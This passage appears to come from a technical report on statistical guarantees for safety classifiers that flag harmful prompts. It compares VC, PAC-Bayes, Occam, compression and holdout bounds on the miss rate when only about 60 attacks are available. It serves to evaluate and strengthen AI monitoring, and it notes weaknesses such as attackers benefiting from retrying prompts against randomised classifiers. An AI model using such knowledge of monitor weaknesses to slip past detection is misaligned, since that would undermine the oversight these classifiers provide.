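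A company with a fixed tolerance for false alarms would rather minimise misses within that limit, a problem statisticians call Neyman–Pearson classification. Aghbalou and colleagues point out that the balanced risk can be seen as a version of this problem with a weight in place of the limit. They also note that one earlier guarantee for the constrained problem can fail with probability δ + exp(−np²). The second term is 96% in the running example, so the guarantee is useless there.

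Equal weighting does not always help the class with the most errors either. Xu and colleagues trained logistic regression on 2% of Covertype, a standard data set with seven classes. The highest error rate for any class was 53.3% with equal weights, 51.1% with no reweighting, and 49.1% with a method that guards against the worst weights within a set.

### A bound for the whole class

Aghbalou and colleagues mainly contribute a proof that the 1/√(np) rate holds for the losses that training minimises, such as logistic loss, as well as for error counts. Their theorem describes a class of classifiers by four quantities. U is the largest possible loss, and σ² is the largest variance that any classifier's loss has on harmful inputs. The other two, v and A, measure capacity. For any ε between 0 and 1, fewer than (A/ε)^v balls of radius εU can cover all the class's loss functions. A class of VC dimension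 d satisfies this condition with v = 2d and A = e².

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average loss on the training positives is within

Kσ √( (v/(np)) × ln(KAU/(δσ√p)) )

of the true average loss on harmful inputs, for every classifier at once. The theorem requires np to be at least 8 ln(1/δ), which makes it unlikely that the sample contains fewer than half the expected number of positives. It also requires np to be at least (U²/σ²) × v times the logarithm in the formula, so that the variance term dominates the other error terms in the proof.

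The same argument works for the negatives, with n(1 − p) in place of np. Combining the two shows that the classifier with the lowest balanced risk in training has a true balanced risk close to the lowest of any classifier in the class. The positives determine how close, because there are so few of them.

The paper calls K an explicit universal constant but does not give its value. The proof starts from an inequality with constants of 60 and 9,216 and later multiplies by four, so K is at least about 37,000. For a threshold at 95% confidence, the second condition would require 81 positives even if K were 1. With K at 37,000, it requires 165, and the margin stays above 100 percentage points until the developer has about 14 billion positives. The bound is therefore useless with 60 positives, but the theorem does establish that, apart from a logarithmic factor, quadrupling the number of positives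 halves the margin, however rare attacks are.

### The fast rate

Aghbalou and colleagues also prove a rate of 1/(np) that holds even when the classifier makes errors on the training data. It applies to the excess risk, which is the trained classifier's balanced risk minus that of the best classifier in the class. It is unsuitable for certifying a miss rate because the best classifier's error is unknown.

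The faster rate depends on a Bernstein condition, which requires the average of f² to be at most a constant B times the average of f, where f is the weighted difference between a classifier's loss and the best classifier's loss on an input. A classifier that is almost as good as the best one must then have almost the same losses on nearly all inputs, so random variation hardly affects the comparison. The condition fails when very different classifiers are about equally good. For example, one might miss requests for malware while the other misses equally common requests for help with weapons, and it would take many examples to tell which is slightly better.

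For linear classifiers with suitable convex losses, the paper proves that the condition holds if the weights and inputs are bounded and neither class's data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. In logistic regression, B grows as e^u, where u is the maximum length of the weight vector. The paper's experiments use u = 10, which makes e^u about 22,000.

The bound on the excess risk is

c × B × (4v + 1) × ln(30A√n/δ) / (2np(1 − p)),

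with p measured in the sample. The proof's formula for c gives about 30,000. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 60 positives, the bound comes to at least 30,000 as well, although the excess risk can never exceed 1. The guarantee also weights the errors by the observed share of positives, and the authors leave open whether it holds with the true share.

Their simulations support the rate much better than the constants. They trained logistic regression on data with two features, using samples of 100 to 10,000 that contained about 5 to 460 positives on average. Across 10,000 repetitions, the excess risk fell in proportion to 1/(np). Measuring the excess risk required large simulated samples from a known distribution, which a developer with 60 real attacks does not have.

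### Nearest neighbours

The same paper shows that the ordinary k-nearest-neighbour rule almost always labels inputs benign when positives are rare. This rule takes a majority vote among the k training examples most similar to an input. The balanced version instead flags the input if positives are at least as common among those k examples as in the whole training set.

The balanced version provably approaches the lowest possible balanced risk if kp, the average number of positives among the neighbours, grows faster than ln n while k/n goes to zero. The proof assumes that inputs have a density bounded above and away from zero on a bounded region, and that the probability of harm, relative to p, changes smoothly.

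These conditions are hard to meet in the running example. For the neighbours to include ten positives on average, k would have to be about 16,700, or a sixth of the data. The theorem's error has two parts, of order √(ln n/(kp)) and (k/n)^(1/d), where d is the number of features. With ten features and this k, they are about 1.1 and 0.8 before constants, which is close to the decision threshold of 1 for the quantity being estimated. Reducing k would increase the first part, and raising it would increase the second.

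In simulations with 10,000 examples, p ranged from 0.1 to 0.001 and k from 10 to 1,000. The classifier did no better than guessing when kp was small, with a balanced risk near 50%, but did well when kp was large. The pattern was similar but noisier in six real data sets after positives were randomly removed, though none of these data sets consisted of prompts.

### What the benign examples contribute

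In *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) bound the excess balanced risk with a separate term for each class. For many common model classes, these terms shrink as one over the square root of the number of real positives and the number of negatives, respectively. In the running example, these rates are 0.13 and 0.003, so removing the term for negatives would hardly change the total.

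Their results cover SMOTE, a popular method that balances the data by creating artificial positives between neighbouring real ones. Generating 100,000 artificial positives does not remove the bound's term for the 60 real ones. It also adds an error of order (k/60)^(1/d), where k is the number of neighbours and d is the number of features. With five neighbours and ten features, this expression is about 0.78.

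*Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) also has separate terms for the two classes, but its constant holds only if the share of positives stays above a fixed level. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data* (2026) again finds a rate for the rare class that depends on the expected number of examples in that class. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) shows that discarding negatives until the classes are balanced gives guarantees similar to those for adding artificial positives, up to logarithmic factors. If discarding nearly all the negatives weakens the guarantee so little, they cannot have contributed much to it.

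*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) studies how reliably minimising a training loss also reduces the balanced error. For the losses it recommends, the guarantee is looser by a factor of 1/√p, which is 41 here. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) develops a framework for imbalanced data but still targets pooled error.

Under the general VC formula, the capacity penalty differs across error rates. The table gives the penalty for each rate, in percentage points, when the developer trains on all the data.

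| Classifier | Miss rate, 60 positives | False alarm rate, 100,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a fixed score | 41 | 1.3 |
| Linear, 10 features | 83 | 3.5 |
| Linear probe, 4,096 activations | 121 | 45 |

With ten million negatives, the threshold's penalty for false alarms would fall to 0.15 points, and the column for misses would stay the same.

Relative deviation bounds are much more useful for false alarms. If a threshold flags 100 of the 100,000 training negatives, the formula of Cortes and colleagues bounds the false alarm rate at 0.25%, compared with the 0.21% holdout bound from 5,000 withheld negatives. So for a simple class and plentiful data, a capacity bound can come close to a holdout bound without withholding any data.

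Abundant negatives can still reduce the number of attacks a classifier misses, as the experiments with spam and dishonest answers suggested. They can also tighten the miss-rate bound by narrowing the choice of classifiers before the developer uses any positives. For example, a developer could train a detector to recognise unusual inputs from benign data alone, and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of them. All 60 positives would then be available for testing, and if the detector missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 4.9%. However, a detector that has never seen an attack may well miss more attacks than one trained on them. The developer could instead use the benign data to choose a prior, which favours some classifiers in advance without ruling out the others.

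## Description length, PAC-Bayes and sample compression

The VC penalty is the same for every classifier in a class, however simple or complex. In description-length, PAC-Bayes and sample-compression bounds, the penalty depends on the classifier that training returned. These bounds can be much lower than the VC bound, but with 60 positives they are rarely lower than the bound from a large holdout set.

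### Unequal shares of δ

The union bound for several candidates gave each an equal share of δ, but the proof also works with unequal shares. The developer can give each classifier c any weight P(c), as long as the weights add up to at most 1, and compute its binomial bound with δ × P(c) in place of δ. The bound for c then fails with probability at most δ × P(c), and these probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ all the bounds hold, including the one for whichever classifier training returns.

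Langford calls this the Occam's razor bound and calls the weights a "prior". They need not express anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but never invalid, provided that the developer fixed it before seeing the positives. If the classifier misses none of m training positives, the bound on its miss rate is

1 − (δ × P(c))^(1/m).

Suppose the developer lists 1,000 suspicious phrases in advance and wants a filter that flags any input containing at least one of up to ten phrases from the list. There are about 2.7 × 10^23 such filters. With equal weights, a filter that catches all 60 positives gets a bound of 61.3%, however few phrases it uses. The developer could instead give half the total weight to filters with one phrase, a quarter to those with two, an eighth to those with three, and so on. A one-phrase filter with no misses then gets a bound of 16.2%, a two-phrase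 filter 25.3% and a three-phrase filter 33.0%. A ten-phrase filter gets 65.5%, slightly worse than with equal weights.

Any fixed code for describing classifiers gives a prior of this kind, in which a classifier that takes b bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−b). For a classifier with no misses, the bound is 24.5% at 20 bits and 70.0% at 100 bits. The code can also record the choices that a learning algorithm makes as it runs. A decision tree, for example, sorts inputs by testing one feature at a time, so its code can list the feature that the algorithm picked at each step. Langford calls the resulting bound a microchoice bound.

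When there are no misses, a classifier trained on all 60 positives gets a bound below 9.5%, the figure for 30 withheld positives, only if its weight is above δ, or 5%. At most 19 classifiers can have that much weight. A bound below 22.1%, the figure for 12 withheld positives, only requires a weight above δ⁴, or one in 160,000.

Langford proves that nobody can improve this bound much using only the sample size, the number of misses, δ and the weight. In his example, each classifier uses its own feature, and the features err independently. Like any union bound, this one is too pessimistic for classifiers that tend to miss the same attacks. If all the classifiers were identical, the ordinary holdout formula would be correct for the training data.

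Unlike with a holdout test, an outside auditor also has to check that the developer committed to the prior before receiving the positives. Otherwise the developer could have put all the prior's weight on the classifier it had already trained.

### A distribution over classifiers

The Occam bound is useless for a classifier with continuous settings, because a smooth prior gives each exact setting a probability of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this by covering a distribution over classifiers. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer again fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the positives. Training returns a posterior distribution Q, which may depend on the data in any way. The guarantee applies to a randomised classifier that draws a new classifier from Q for each input.

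The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior,

KL(Q ‖ P) = the average of ln(Q(c)/P(c)) over classifiers c drawn from Q.

The divergence is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on classifiers that have low probability under P. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats. If Q puts all its probability on a single classifier c, the divergence is ln(1/P(c)), the same penalty as in the Occam bound.

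The standard version is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

KL(training miss rate ‖ true miss rate) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m,

where the divergence on the left is the one between two coin biases, and both miss rates are averages over Q.

The proof starts with a single fixed classifier, for which exp(m × KL(training miss rate ‖ true miss rate)) averages at most 2√m over random samples. The same is true of its average over the prior P, because the prior doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, that average over the prior exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. A change of measure then moves from the prior to the posterior Q, using the fact that the average of any function under Q is at most KL(Q ‖ P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. This holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so the developer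 can look at the data and choose the Q that minimises the bound. Convexity then gives the bound for the averaged miss rates.

If no classifier drawn from Q misses any of the 60 positives, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 9.1% at zero divergence and 16.4% at 5 nats. This is lower than the bound from a test with no misses on 30 withheld positives only if the divergence is below about 0.26 nats, which means that training has hardly moved Q from the prior. If the test has only 12 withheld positives, again with no misses, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is lower when the divergence is below about 9.2 nats.

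Part of the problem is the term ln(2√m), which adds 2.74 nats for 60 positives. Olivier Catoni's version does without it, but the developer has to choose a constant β > 0 in advance. The true miss rate is then at most

[1 − exp(−β × training miss rate − (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ))/m)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

A fairly large β suits a developer who expects almost no training misses. The table gives the bounds for 60 positives and no misses. The penalty in the Occam bound is ln(1/P(c)).

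| Penalty in nats | Occam | PAC-Bayes-kl | Catoni, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 16.4% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 23.1% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 31.8% | 34.9% | 32.1% |
| 50 | 58.7% | 60.5% | 59.1% |

Catoni's version of the PAC-Bayes bound is tighter than the bound from a 30-example holdout set if the KL divergence between posterior and prior is no more than just under 3 nats. For a 12-example holdout set, the limit is about 11.9 nats.

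In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) study a general theorem that yields most of the known PAC-Bayes bounds, depending on the function used to compare training and true error. They prove that no function chosen before seeing the data can give a bound that is smaller, on average, than the PAC-Bayes-kl formula with the ln(2√m) term deleted. At zero divergence, that formula is the Chernoff form of the holdout bound. The exact binomial calculation is tighter than the Chernoff form whenever there are any misses, so none of these PAC-Bayes bounds can match it in general.

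*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) removes the extra term in a different way for a finite class of equally weighted classifiers. For 50 classifiers and 60 positives with no misses, this lowers the bound from 14.9% to 10.9%. However, the improved bound is the Chernoff form of the Occam bound, which was already available.

### Margins instead of weights

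The PAC-Bayes penalty need not grow with the number of adjustable weights. Langford shows this for linear classifiers with a threshold of zero. Under the prior, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior has the same variance, but its mean is shifted a distance μ from zero in the direction of the trained weights. The divergence between them is μ²/2, whether there are ten weights or 4,096.

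The number of training misses depends on each attack's margin, which is the cosine of the angle between the attack's features and the trained weights. The probability that a classifier drawn from the posterior misses an attack with margin γ equals the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μγ. A larger μ therefore reduces the training misses but increases the penalty. The developer can pick the best μ after training because the bound holds for all values of μ.

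If each of the 60 positives has a margin of 0.5, the best μ is a little over 4 and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is about 27%. If every margin is 0.1, no μ gives a bound below about 67%. Both results improve on the VC bounds for a linear probe on 4,096 activations, which were all 100% or more, but the developer needs unusually large margins to get a useful bound.

### From a random classifier to a fixed one

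Retrying a prompt helps an attacker against this randomised classifier, as it did with cross-validation. The developer could instead use the majority vote under the posterior Q, which gives the same answer each time a prompt is retried. If the vote misses an attack, at least half of the classifiers in Q miss it. The vote's miss rate is therefore at most twice the average under Q, so a bound of 9.1% becomes 18.2%. Langford notes that the vote may do no worse than the average in practice, but that this is not true in general.

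The developer can instead draw one classifier from Q and keep it. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) prove "disintegrated" bounds for this case, in which δ also covers the chance of an unlucky draw. A fixed algorithm must produce the posterior, and the developer may draw only once. Their bound replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a related quantity that is never smaller, and adds ln(8/δ²) to the penalty. They consider the addition acceptable because it comes to about 0.002 per example with 5,000 examples. With 60 positives it comes to 0.13 per example, and the bound rises from 9.1% to 20.6% even at zero divergence.

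An earlier bound by Omar Rivasplata and colleagues doesn't have this extra penalty. It replaces the average in KL(Q ‖ P) with the value of ln(Q(c)/P(c)) for the classifier drawn. Viallard and colleagues found that this value can vary a lot between draws, which made the bound harder to minimise during training. With so few positives, the earlier bound still seems the better choice for the final calculation.

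### A prior from the benign examples

All these bounds depend on a prior that already favours good classifiers. The developer can use the 100,000 negatives to choose this prior, but not the 60 positives.

The developer can use the negatives to choose the prior because the bound concerns only the miss rate, and the positives and negatives are independent given the labels. Knowing the negatives does not change the probability of drawing a misleading set of positives, so a prior computed from the negatives is as valid as one fixed before any data arrived. The argument would fail for pooled error, because the negatives would then be part of the sample used to compute the bound. For a bound on the false alarm rate, the developer could instead use the positives to choose the prior.

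In the phrase filter, for example, common phrases would cause too many false alarms. If only 50 of the 1,000 phrases are rare enough in the benign examples, the developer can divide the weight for one-phrase filters among those 50, which lowers the bound for a one-phrase filter with no misses from 16.2% to 11.9%.

For a linear classifier, the developer could train a detector of unusual inputs on the negatives and centre the prior on its weights. Training on all the data then moves the weights away from that centre. If the prior and posterior are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the weights move three standard deviations, the penalty is 3²/2, or 4.5 nats. With no misses among the positives, the bound is 15.7% in the PAC-Bayes-kl form and 11.8% in Catoni's form with β = 5.

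Such figures depend on how much one can learn about attacks from the benign data. A detector of unusual inputs may give a high score to a rare dialect and a low one to a politely worded request for malware. If training has to correct many such mistakes, the posterior will be far from the prior and the penalty will be large. A wider prior reduces the penalty for the same shift, but this calculation requires the posterior to be equally wide, so more of the classifiers drawn from it will miss attacks.

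### Spending some positives on the prior

The developer could also learn a better prior from part of the data, including some of the positives, and compute the bound on the rest. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) describes this as a major technique for designing good priors. The posterior can still use all the data, so the final classifier loses no training examples, unlike one tested on a holdout set.

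Learning the prior from some of the positives leaves fewer for the bound. With 30 positives for the prior and 30 for the bound, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 16.4% at zero divergence, the same as with all 60 positives at a divergence of 5 nats. Each nat of divergence also counts twice as much, because the formula divides by 30 instead of 60. The split is therefore worthwhile only if the divergence from the original prior is more than 5 nats plus twice the divergence from the learned one. Many trained classifiers are well above that threshold, so a learned prior often helps. But the exact holdout bound from the same 30 positives is 9.5%, and the only advantage of a 16.4% PAC-Bayes bound is that it applies to a classifier trained on all 60.

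*Recursive PAC-Bayes* recovers some of the lost information. Call the distribution learned from the first part π and the final posterior ρ. For any constant γ fixed in advance,

miss rate of ρ = (miss rate of ρ − γ × miss rate of π) + γ × miss rate of π.

The developer bounds the two parts separately. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis that includes the method, explains why the bound on the last part can use all the data. π is the prior for ρ, but it is also a posterior relative to an original, uninformed prior, and a posterior may depend on any of the data used to compute its bound. Only the bound on the difference in brackets has to leave out the examples that shaped π. That difference varies little if ρ and π mostly miss the same attacks, so fewer examples may be enough to bound it.

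The developer can repeat the step with a sequence of priors, each learned from more data. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) states the recursion for general losses, not only for counts of errors. But each step needs its own bound, and all the bounds must hold at the same time. With 60 positives, a long sequence would leave very few for bounding the last difference.

### Classifiers that depend on a few attacks

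Sample compression bounds need no prior over classifiers. They apply when a few training examples completely determine the learned classifier. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986. The standard example is the support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by as wide a gap as possible. Its boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples at or inside the edges of the gap, so deleting all the others and retraining gives the same boundary.

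Suppose the developer had decided in advance to train on positives number 7 and 31 and all the negatives. The other 58 positives would be an ordinary holdout set, and if the classifier missed none of them, the bound would be 5.0%. But the training algorithm selected those two using all 60. The union bound corrects for this by covering all 1,770 pairs that could have been selected and every possible number of supporting positives. For k supporting positives out of m, Langford's version divides δ by m × (m choose k) and applies the binomial bound to the other m − k.

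If the classifier misses none of the other positives, the bound is about 22% with two supporting positives and 66% with 20. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2024), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, describe a variant that gives more of δ to small sets instead of dividing it equally among the sizes, which changes these bounds to 20% and 68%. Their framework also allows a short message alongside the examples. For instance, a classifier that applies a threshold to one of ten scores may need one stored attack to set the threshold and a message identifying the score. The message has ten possible values, so it adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the penalty.

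Only harmful supporting examples count towards the bound on the miss rate. Given the labels, the negatives can be treated as fixed when bounding the error on the positives, so the developer can use all 100,000 negatives to rebuild the classifier without loosening the bound. If a support vector machine has 100 benign and five harmful support vectors, k is 5 and the bound is 34%. Treating the whole data set as one sample would mean counting all 105. With no errors on any other example, the bound on the pooled error would then be 0.83%, and dividing by the prevalence would give a bound of 1,390% on the miss rate.

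Sharper bounds exist for algorithms with a property called preference, which means that removing unselected examples from the data set does not change which examples the algorithm selects. Support vector machines have this property. The bounds limit the probability that adding one new example would change the selection. If a support vector machine misses a new attack, adding that attack to the training data would make it a support vector and change the selection, so the bounds also apply to the miss rate.

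The table compares the bounds for 60 positives. The second column is for a developer who chose the supporting positives in advance and tested on the rest.

| Supporting positives | Chosen in advance | Preference bound | Langford's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 14% | 22% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 22% | 34% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 33% | 47% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 52% | 66% |

With five supporting attacks, choosing the examples after seeing them raises the bound from 5.3% to 22%, even with the sharper formula. The developer would get about the same bound by training on 48 positives and testing on 12.

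Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, prove that the preference bound can't be lowered without further assumptions. In their construction, the examples are random numbers between 0 and 1. The algorithm selects them from smallest to largest, stopping at the first one that isn't below the limit for its position. They set the limits just above the bound for each number of selected examples, so the bound fails whenever the algorithm stops before selecting everything. As the limits approach the bound, the probability that it fails approaches δ.

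Most learning algorithms depend on all their training data. Pick-to-Learn, a procedure that Bazinet and colleagues use for neural networks and decision trees, changes how a model trains so that compression bounds apply. Our developer would start with a classifier trained on the negatives alone, find the attack on which it does worst, add that attack to the training set and retrain. The developer would repeat these steps until the classifier caught every attack it had not trained on. The bound depends on the number of attacks added, not on the size of the model.

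If five attacks are enough, the bound is 22% whether the classifier is a small probe or a large network. The drawback is that the model trains on only those five attacks, while the other 55 are used to help choose the five and decide when to stop.

### Decision trees and support vector machines

Langford compared the microchoice form of the Occam bound with the holdout bound on decision trees, using 13 standard data sets with between 15 and 12,960 examples. He trained on all of each data set for the Occam bound, and on 80% for the holdout bound, with the remaining 20% used for testing. The Occam bound was always below 100%, unlike many training-set bounds, and was sometimes lower than the holdout bound on small data sets.

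Langford's *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (2002) gives exact figures for δ = 0.1. The table shows the bounds on pooled error for all five data sets with fewer than 100 examples and for two larger ones. The last column is a bound that uses both the training and test results.

| Data set | Examples | Holdout | Microchoice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 15 | 96.5% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
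| Yellow | 16 | 96.5% | 90.2% | 78.9% |
| Adult | 20 | 43.8% | 60.5% | 43.8% |
| Lung | 32 | 90.7% | 96.3% | 87.1% |
| Postop | 90 | 67.1% | 49.8% | 44.6% |
| Votes | 435 | 6.0% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| Balance | 625 | 28.7% | 40.5% | 31.3% |

The microchoice bound was lower than the holdout bound on three of the five smallest data sets, but the holdout bound was lower on all eight data sets with 200 examples or more. Langford concludes that training-set bounds are better below 100 examples, which slightly overstates the results for the microchoice bound.

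The 80/20 split also put the holdout method at a disadvantage. It left only three shuttle examples for testing, too few for a tight holdout bound. For our developer, the same split would leave 12 positives for testing, and the Occam bound for a fairly simple classifier could be tighter than a holdout bound based on those 12. It would be much harder for the Occam bound to beat a holdout bound based on 30.

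The results for support vector machines were less favourable to training-set bounds. Langford used eight data sets with 145 to 1,428 examples, trained on 70% and tested on 30%, and set δ to 0.01. The PAC-Bayes margin bound gave informative values, unlike the margin bounds he describes as traditionally impractical. But the holdout bound was tighter, even when the PAC-Bayes calculation could use all the data. The compression bound did not work well for support vector machines, although it suits other algorithms that aim for few supporting examples.

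### Combining training and test results

A developer who withholds some positives can still use the training result. The simplest way to combine the two is to give each bound half of δ and report the lower one. For 30 withheld positives and no misses, this raises the holdout bound from 9.5% to 11.6%, so the reported bound is at most 11.6% even if the training bound turns out to be useless. However, this method can't produce a number lower than both bounds.

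Langford's combined method uses both the training and test results to bound the true error rate. For each possible rate, it computes how probable each result would be, multiplies the two probabilities, and discards the rate if the product is too small. Two moderately improbable results can together rule out an error rate that neither would rule out alone, much as results from two test sets could.

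Combining the microchoice and holdout bounds lowered the holdout bound on four of the 13 data sets, left it unchanged on four and raised it by at most 2.6 percentage points on five. All four decreases were on data sets with fewer than 100 examples, and three of the decreases were larger than 17 points. A combined bound could therefore be worthwhile for a developer with few positives and a short description of the classifier, but the developer has to fix both the method and the prior before seeing the results.

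### An experiment with 30 and 60 examples

Standard learning algorithms don't try to minimise any of these bounds, so a comparison based on those algorithms may underrate PAC-Bayes. Foong and colleagues tried to make each bound perform as well as possible. They generated 80,000 small classification problems in which the input was a single number between −2 and 2 and the label depended on whether a smooth random curve was above or below zero at that input. Each problem had 30 labelled examples in one version of the experiment and 60 in the other, split roughly equally between the two classes.

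They then trained neural networks to act as learning algorithms that take a whole data set and return a distribution over classifiers. For PAC-Bayes, they trained the network to minimise the bound, and it could also learn a prior from part of each data set. For the holdout method, they trained it to minimise error on the withheld examples. They varied the share of examples used for the prior, or for training in the holdout method, from 0 to 80%, and compared the average bounds on 1,024 new problems with δ = 0.1.

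When the prior used 40% of the data, two PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than any Chernoff holdout bound obtained. One was Catoni's bound, and the other used a comparison function that the network had learned. These two bounds were nearly identical, while the PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest of the PAC-Bayes methods.

The exact binomial bound, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, was the lowest of all. With 60 positives, this split would leave 24 for training and 36 for testing. If the classifier missed none of the 36, the bound would be 8.0% at 95% confidence.

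However, at the same 40% split, the holdout classifiers' true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifiers, which had learned from all the data. The holdout method still gave the better guarantee because its bound was much closer to the true error. A developer who cares most about catching attacks might reasonably prefer the PAC-Bayes classifier and accept a guarantee that understates its performance.

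The size of the difference may not carry over to safety classifiers. The experiment's problems had one input feature and balanced classes, and each learning algorithm had been trained on 80,000 similar problems. A developer with 60 real attacks has no such collection, so its PAC-Bayes bounds would probably be looser than those in the experiment. But a classifier that starts from a pretrained language model may lose less than the experiment's classifiers did by training on 24 examples instead of 60.

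## How the comparison changes as the model class grows

The holdout bound does not depend on how a classifier works, but capacity bounds for 60 positives can range from 5% to 100%. As a model class grows, its capacity bound eventually becomes looser than the holdout bound. For a finite class, we can calculate the exact size at which this happens.

### The crossover for a finite class

Suppose the developer lists |H| classifiers before seeing m positives, trains on all m and ends up with a classifier that misses none of them. The union bound then puts its miss rate at no more than

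1 − (δ/|H|)^(1/m).

Alternatively, the developer withholds a share α of the positives, trains on the rest and finds no misses among the αm withheld. The holdout bound is

1 − δ^(1/(αm)).

The finite-class bound is lower when (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m is less than ln(1/δ)/(αm). Multiplying both sides by m leaves

ln|H| < (1/α − 1) × ln(1/δ).

The comparison does not depend on the number of positives, so the limits found for 60 positives at δ = 0.05 also hold for 60,000. The finite-class bound is tighter than the holdout bound for fewer than 20 classifiers with a half split, and for fewer than 160,000 with an 80/20 split. Requiring more confidence favors the finite-class bound, because the holdout method must reach that confidence with fewer examples. At 99% confidence, the limits rise to 100 and 100 million.

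The same inequality gives the size of the test set that would match a capacity bound. For a class of 1,000 classifiers, the break-even share is 30%, so making no errors on all 60 training positives gives about the same bound as making no errors on 18 withheld positives. For a class of a million, the matching number of withheld positives is about 11.

The choice of bound matters less when there are more positives. With 1,000 classifiers and half the positives held out for the holdout bound, the VC-style bound is 15.2% and the holdout bound is 9.5% for 60 positives. For 6,000 positives, they are 0.17% and 0.10%, so a developer could reasonably accept the looser VC-style bound and train on all the positives.

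### Misses and weaker classifiers

If both methods observe the same miss rate above zero, the crossover stays the same in the Chernoff form and falls slightly in the exact calculation. With one miss among 30 withheld positives and two among 60 training positives, the finite-class bound is tighter only if the class has fewer than 12 classifiers, compared with fewer than 20 when there are no misses.

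The observed rates will usually differ, though, because the classifier trained on all 60 attacks has twice as many training attacks as the other and is evaluated on those same attacks. The table assumes that this classifier catches all 60, and gives the largest model class for which its bound is still below the holdout bound.

| Misses among 30 withheld | Holdout bound | Largest class with a lower bound |
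|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 777 |
| 2 | 19.5% | about 23,000 |
| 3 | 23.9% | about 630,000 |

A single unlucky miss in the test set changes the comparison considerably. But a class of a few hundred simple classifiers may not contain one that catches all 60 attacks. If the best of 777 classifiers misses two attacks, its error bound is 21.7%, up from 14.9% with no misses.

The two bounds also apply to different classifiers, and the classifier with the lower bound may perform worse, as it did in Foong and colleagues' small-sample experiment. Their holdout classifiers did have the practical advantage of becoming almost deterministic during training, whereas the PAC-Bayes classifiers kept some randomness, which helps an attacker who retries.

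### A threshold on a fixed score

The crossover formula doesn't apply to thresholds because they form an infinite class. They still have a better capacity bound than a list of two classifiers.

Suppose the score comes from a model built without the 60 positives, and the developer puts the threshold at the lowest score among them, so that the classifier catches all 60. For any rate ε, let t be the score below which a share ε of all attacks fall. The classifier's miss rate exceeds ε only if the lowest of the 60 scores lies above t, which requires all 60 attacks to score above t. That happens with probability (1 − ε)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a bound of 4.9%, exactly what 60 withheld positives would give. (If attacks can have equal scores, the probability is no higher, so the bound still holds.)

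Choosing among thresholds does not loosen the bound, because thresholds are nested. Raising a threshold can only add misses, so the developer can be misled by the infinite class exactly when the classifier with threshold t looks perfect on the sample. Only that one event matters, so no union bound is needed. The general VC argument does not use this nesting, which is why it gave 41%, and 17% in its sharpest form.

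No split of the data gives as low a bound. Withholding 59 attacks gives a bound of 5.0% at best and leaves only one attack to set the threshold. The miss rate is typically lower than the bound and averages 1 in 61, or 1.6%, because a 61st attack is as likely as any of the other 60 to have the lowest score.

The method's weakness is false alarms. A single attack with an unusually low score among the 60 can lower the threshold until the classifier flags a large share of ordinary traffic. The developer can still measure the false alarm rate well, because only the attacks set the threshold, so any benign examples not used to build the score can serve as a holdout set.

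If the false alarm rate is too high, the developer may want to let the classifier miss the one or two lowest-scoring attacks. A developer who decides how many to miss before seeing the scores gets the ordinary binomial bounds for 60 examples, which are 7.7% with one miss and 10.1% with two. Choosing among zero, one and two misses after seeing the scores requires dividing δ by three, which gives bounds of 6.6%, 9.7% and 12.3%, respectively.

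A model may also return several scores, as Iris Content Guard does for its 14 categories of harm. If the developer picks the one of the 14 that best separates the examples and sets the threshold at the lowest score it gives a positive example, the bound is 9.0%. With 20 scores, the bound would be no better than the one from holding out half the positives.

### From a list of prompts to a fine-tuned model

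The crossover formula covers a list of prompts because the list is a finite class. A sparse probe, which uses only a few of the main model's activations, also needs the threshold result. The simplest sparse probe compares a single activation with a threshold. If the developer searches all 4,096 activations in both directions, there are 8,192 candidates. Applying the exact threshold bound to each and dividing δ among them gives a bound of 18.1%, which is worse than withholding 30 positives but better than withholding 12. The bound gets worse quickly as the probe reads more activations. For a linear classifier on the best two, the hypergeometric version of the VC bound is 50%, and for the best ten it is 95%. Most of the increase comes from the search, since the bound is 62.5% when the developer fixes the ten beforehand.

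With a dense linear probe on all 4,096 activations, the VC bounds reach 100%. An attention probe learns a second set of weights, which determine how much each word or word fragment in the prompt counts towards the score. When these weights are all zero, all words and fragments count equally and the probe is a dense linear probe that averages over the prompt. Attention probes therefore include all such linear probes, so any worst-case bound for them must be at least as high.

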